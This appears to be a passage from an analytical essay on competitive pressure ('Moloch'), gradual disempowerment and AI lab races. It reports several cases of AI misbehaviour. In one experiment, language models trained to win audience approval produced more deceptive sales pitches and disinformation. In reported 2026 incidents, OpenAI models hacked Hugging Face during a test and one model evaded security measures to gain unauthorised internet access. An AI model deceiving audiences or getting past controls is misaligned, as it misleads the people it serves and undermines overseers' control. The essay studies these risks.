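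Another comment on Millidge's talk compared such AI systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. That is useful, but nobody values a corporation for its own sake, and a world of only corporations would be dead. This is the most serious objection to Millidge's argument, because competition may preserve trust and reciprocity for their usefulness yet leave nobody to enjoy the results.

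Both sides can accept Millidge's history. It shows that harsh competition once produced creatures who love music and their children, but not that more competition would keep them that way.

### Training AI models to win over an audience

Alexander had warned that what pleases customers and voters may not serve them. Batu El and James Zou (2025) tested for this in an experiment with language models in *Moloch's Bargain*.

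The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another language model, playing twenty people with different personalities, chose between them. In the simpler training method, the researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

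Finally, each trained model competed against its untrained version on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms. According to the abstract, sales rose 6.3%, votes 4.9% and engagement 7.5%, while deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, election disinformation 22.3% and social media disinformation 188.6%. But the two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models. The table shows each model's results after text feedback side by side.

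| Task and type of deception | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
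| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The largest increase, 188.6%, was from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so success did not require deception.

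El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the sales gains were real. It is weaker evidence of how people would respond to the deception, because participants couldn't buy the product and find out that the pitch was wrong. Real customers can check claims, leave bad reviews and sue, as El and Zou partly acknowledged.

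The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the simulated people's life stories with basic facts such as age and income, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The experiment supports one step of Alexander's argument, that a competitor can drift into giving up honesty while trying to win approval. It doesn't test the next step, in which honest competitors go out of business, because none of the models could go bankrupt or lose customers over time. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed theoretically that competition can also help users. A person who consults several AI systems, each with different wrong goals, can do almost as well as with one that fully shares the person's goals.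 This requires the person's goals to be close to some weighted mixture of the systems' goals.

### Values that are bad at competing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk, "Can Goodness Compete?", that Alexander's essay treats two problems with different solutions as one. In the first, competition leaves every competitor worse off, as on the lake, so everyone would welcome an agreement and the solution is to coordinate. In the second, good values lose because they are a handicap, and the winners have no reason to want an agreement. Some of the rats that stopped making art, for example, may never have cared about it and so gave up nothing.

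One standard argument, which Carlsmith traced to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to hope that good values are not a handicap. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can copy every move of a rival who wants to fill it with paperclips, gathering resources just as ruthlessly and using them differently only at the end. People wouldn't have to compete themselves. AI systems could compete on behalf of human values, just as parents who are no good at fighting can hire a security guard to protect their children.

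Carlsmith thought this could fail against what he called locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even paperclips, would lose it by copying the locust. They also couldn't bargain with the locust to stop, because burning resources is what it wants. He accepted that locusts might keep intelligence or cooperation because these traits are useful, as Millidge would expect, but much of what people care about could still disappear.

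Stopping locusts means restraining competition, and Carlsmith warned that this could take a frightening amount of control. A power strong enough to prevent anyone from ever becoming a locust could also oppress people or keep society from changing. He still thought the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal.

The harm from leaving locusts alone depends partly on whether a galaxy is easier to defend than to seize. One commenter put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%, and therefore estimated that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The commenter still wanted serious restraints wherever attackers have the advantage, and for as long as nobody knows which side does.

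## What the argument implies for AI races

Carlsmith's locusts belong to a future in which advanced AIs compete for galaxies. Companies are competing to build advanced AI now, and people often defend that race with Moloch fatalism, arguing that if one company slows down, another will overtake it. Whether developers have to race is a separate question from whether human values would survive competition among the AIs they build. Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander bears on the first question, but he never meant it to cover the second.

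### Why Mowshowitz made an exception for advanced AI

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Mowshowitz wrote that people face ruinous incentives every day and answer "not today". He added that this answer would fail against an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person), but complained that people talked as if one were already loose in the world. He limited his reply to shorter-term problems and did not explain why AGI was an exception.

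He explained it in a 2025 essay, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The essay is a commentary on a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, who argued that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. They called this gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. Their argument has six steps:

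1. Governments, economies and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. As AI replaces human work, people lose both kinds of influence. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.
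4. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may follow them more effectively than humans do.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

Mowshowitz agreed with nearly all of this, though he thought taxes mattered less than the paper suggested. In his view, people restrain the powerful through their ability to strike, rebel or simply not be there to do the work. Even dictators need subjects who are alive and able to produce and fight. He also thought that institutions often serve people terribly, and that societies survive this because they have so much surplus to waste. That surplus is a national form of slack, and he expected that much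 fiercer competition among AIs would use it up.

The protections Mowshowitz described in 2019, such as a farmer's fondness for sharp cheddar, mostly depend on a person making a choice. He expected AI owners to take people out of such decisions, because an AI that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't. Owners who insisted on approving everything would lose to those who let their AIs act alone, even if no AI disobeyed anyone or conspired with other AIs.

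This argument has the same form as the fatalists' reasoning that Mowshowitz criticised, but it is consistent with his criticism because he gives reasons why the usual protections would fail. AIs can also be copied at will, so competitors could multiply rapidly, which they don't do in his account of markets. But he still has to show that the competition would be fierce enough to overcome people's strong interest in staying in charge.

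*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues this point further. If AIs do what their owners intend, people who own shares and land will keep receiving income from them after wages disappear. Competition may push an owner to let an AI invest without supervision, but not to give the AI the money. The heads of the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. Only a few dozen people would be involved, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, so they could probably agree to stop. The likely result is that a few people hold nearly all the power. The notes put the chance that *every* human loses power, despite well-behaved AI, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals.

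When the economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point, Mowshowitz answered that many people would choose to make their AIs fully independent. Some surely would, but he doesn't show that competition would reward them for it. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that everyone must lose control. But everyone outside the few dozen would still lose their bargaining power, much as Kulveit and his colleagues describe.

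Mowshowitz knew of no good solution. The paper suggests taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but he expected overseers who slowed things down to lose their jobs. He also thought stopping people from using such AI would take far more coordination than stopping companies from building it. If he is right, the best time to act is during the present race.

### Whether racing is in a developer's interest

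Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the companies are in a race in the sense that matters. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she compared them to chess champions competing at an event that only gives prizes for checkers. The companies' behaviour shows what they believe about the prizes, but they could be wrong. She also imagined cities hurrying to bring in wooden horses before their enemies could. Each horse might hold treasure or soldiers, and a city that doesn't know which has no obvious reason to want the biggest one first.

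Grace had made a broader case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She suspected that people worried about AI treat any economic pressure as unlimited, and Mowshowitz made nearly the same objection to Moloch fatalism. Her counterexamples were valuable technologies that people have held back. By her account, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification of people, even without a formal agreement. These cases show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence about AI because a strep vaccine would not have given one country power over the others.

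Grace also thought coordination might be easier than people assume. *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) names four people who have warned about AI while racing to build it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She asked whether a pause would really fail to happen if these four decided together that they wanted one. She recognised that China's leader would have to agree too, and asked what exactly made that impossible. These are good questions, but she didn't answer them. The four also have investors to satisfy, and a pause would need a way to catch anyone who secretly continued.

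A simpler explanation for the race is that developers think the danger is small, or that they can make it small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who believes this expects to get something worth having, so he is not caught in a trap. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, is less confident. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he gave a rough 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction.

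The main argument against slowing AI development is that rivals would carry on. Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Alexander had raised a similar worry, that a campaign to slow AI would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would build it first. Grace listed this among the objections to her view.

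### A race between two labs

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these beliefs. Two labs each choose whether to go slowly or race. Winning is worth 100 to a lab and losing is worth 60, but a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one races and 50% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that races alone always wins, and labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

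If both labs go slowly, each can expect 0.9 × (100 + 60)/2 = 72. If only one races, it can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70, and its rival 0.7 × 60 = 42. If both race, each can expect 0.5 × (100 + 60)/2 = 40. Each lab therefore does better by going slowly, whatever its rival does. If these labs are racing, they are making a mistake, and Grace suspects that real labs are too.

Small changes to the assumptions produce quite different games. In each pair of numbers below, the first is a lab's expected payoff from going slowly and the second is its expected payoff from racing.

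| Change to the example | If the rival goes slowly | If the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 or 70 | 42 or 40 | Go slowly |
| Losing is worth only 20 | 54 or 70 | 14 or 30 | Race |
| Every risk is a tenth as large | 79 or 97 | 58 or 76 | Race |
| The risk is 50% even if only one lab races | 72 or 50 | 30 or 40 | Copy the rival |

When losing is worth only 20, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma and each end up with 30 when they could have had 54. With the original risks, racing becomes the better choice once losing is worth less than about 56. An American lab might dread losing to China but not much mind losing to another American lab, so it could be trapped in a race with a Chinese rival but not with an American one.

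The example also shows that "they won't stop" is not enough reason to race. With the original numbers, a lab does better by going slowly even if it knows its rival will race. To justify racing, it must also believe that losing would be very bad, that the risk is low, or that its own restraint would hardly reduce the risk.

If labs believe the risks are a tenth of their true size, both will race, each expecting 76 when the true figure is 40. No agreement between them would fix this unless something first changed their minds about the danger. In the last row, by contrast, neither lab would gain by breaking an agreement to go slowly, so each only needs confidence that the other will keep it. None of these figures counts the harm to everyone else, who would suffer the catastrophe without having entered the race, so a race can be a sensible gamble for both labs and still be terrible for the world.

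### What the labs did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures in a later count. It describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, rather than stopping its progress.

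Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. He quoted an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, and he noted that SpaceX's AI developers were conspicuously missing. The letter is strong evidence that many insiders would welcome a way to slow down together. It doesn't show that they are right about their incentives, and Mowshowitz thought the labs were neglecting safety work even by selfish standards, since he expected more of it to increase their sales.

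Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving concluded that it was no longer rational for anyone at a leading lab to work on making AI more capable. He wrote, "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma," arguing that the situation was very dangerous and that each person or lab that stopped would make it easier for others to stop. He added that his conclusion depended on how great the danger was.

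Mowshowitz, writing in August, accepted the form of Irving's argument, that at some point the danger of continuing outweighs the disadvantages of stopping, even if nobody else stops. He didn't think the labs had reached that point, but he was much less confident of this than two weeks earlier. He opposed a full pause for the time being and wanted everyone to get ready to slow down. In the same post he quoted the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wrote that the leading US companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. Hammond proposed an industry agreement to coordinate delays, with a narrow exemption from competition law.

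In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. Altman backed him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Musk also responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Karpf was not reassured, because Anthropic was winning the race at the time and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Those are fair reasons to discount what the companies say, but Anthropic's lead also suggests why it could act, since a leading company has slack that its rivals don't have.

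On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, making AI behave as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had gone public only eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A strict fatalist would not have expected a company with so many new shareholders to give up any advantage.

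Anthropic may not have given up much by the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland, who published the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thought it was slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, which could matter more. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Even the estimated 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would be well short of the "extra year or two" that he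 had hoped pacing might provide, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on the day of Anthropic's announcement with an essay of their own. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. So OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, did not publicly treat the delay as a chance to pull ahead. But proposals are easy to make, and neither company has shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place.

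Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he wanted American developers to resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. He thought making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

Mowshowitz gave his latest view on 2 December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. He was less impressed by Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can make good safety practices a competitive advantage. Amodei's evidence is that rivals become interested in a practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepted that this happens,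 but he called Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He argued that by trying to lead in both safety and capability, the company encourages its rivals to copy those standards and to race towards superintelligence as well.
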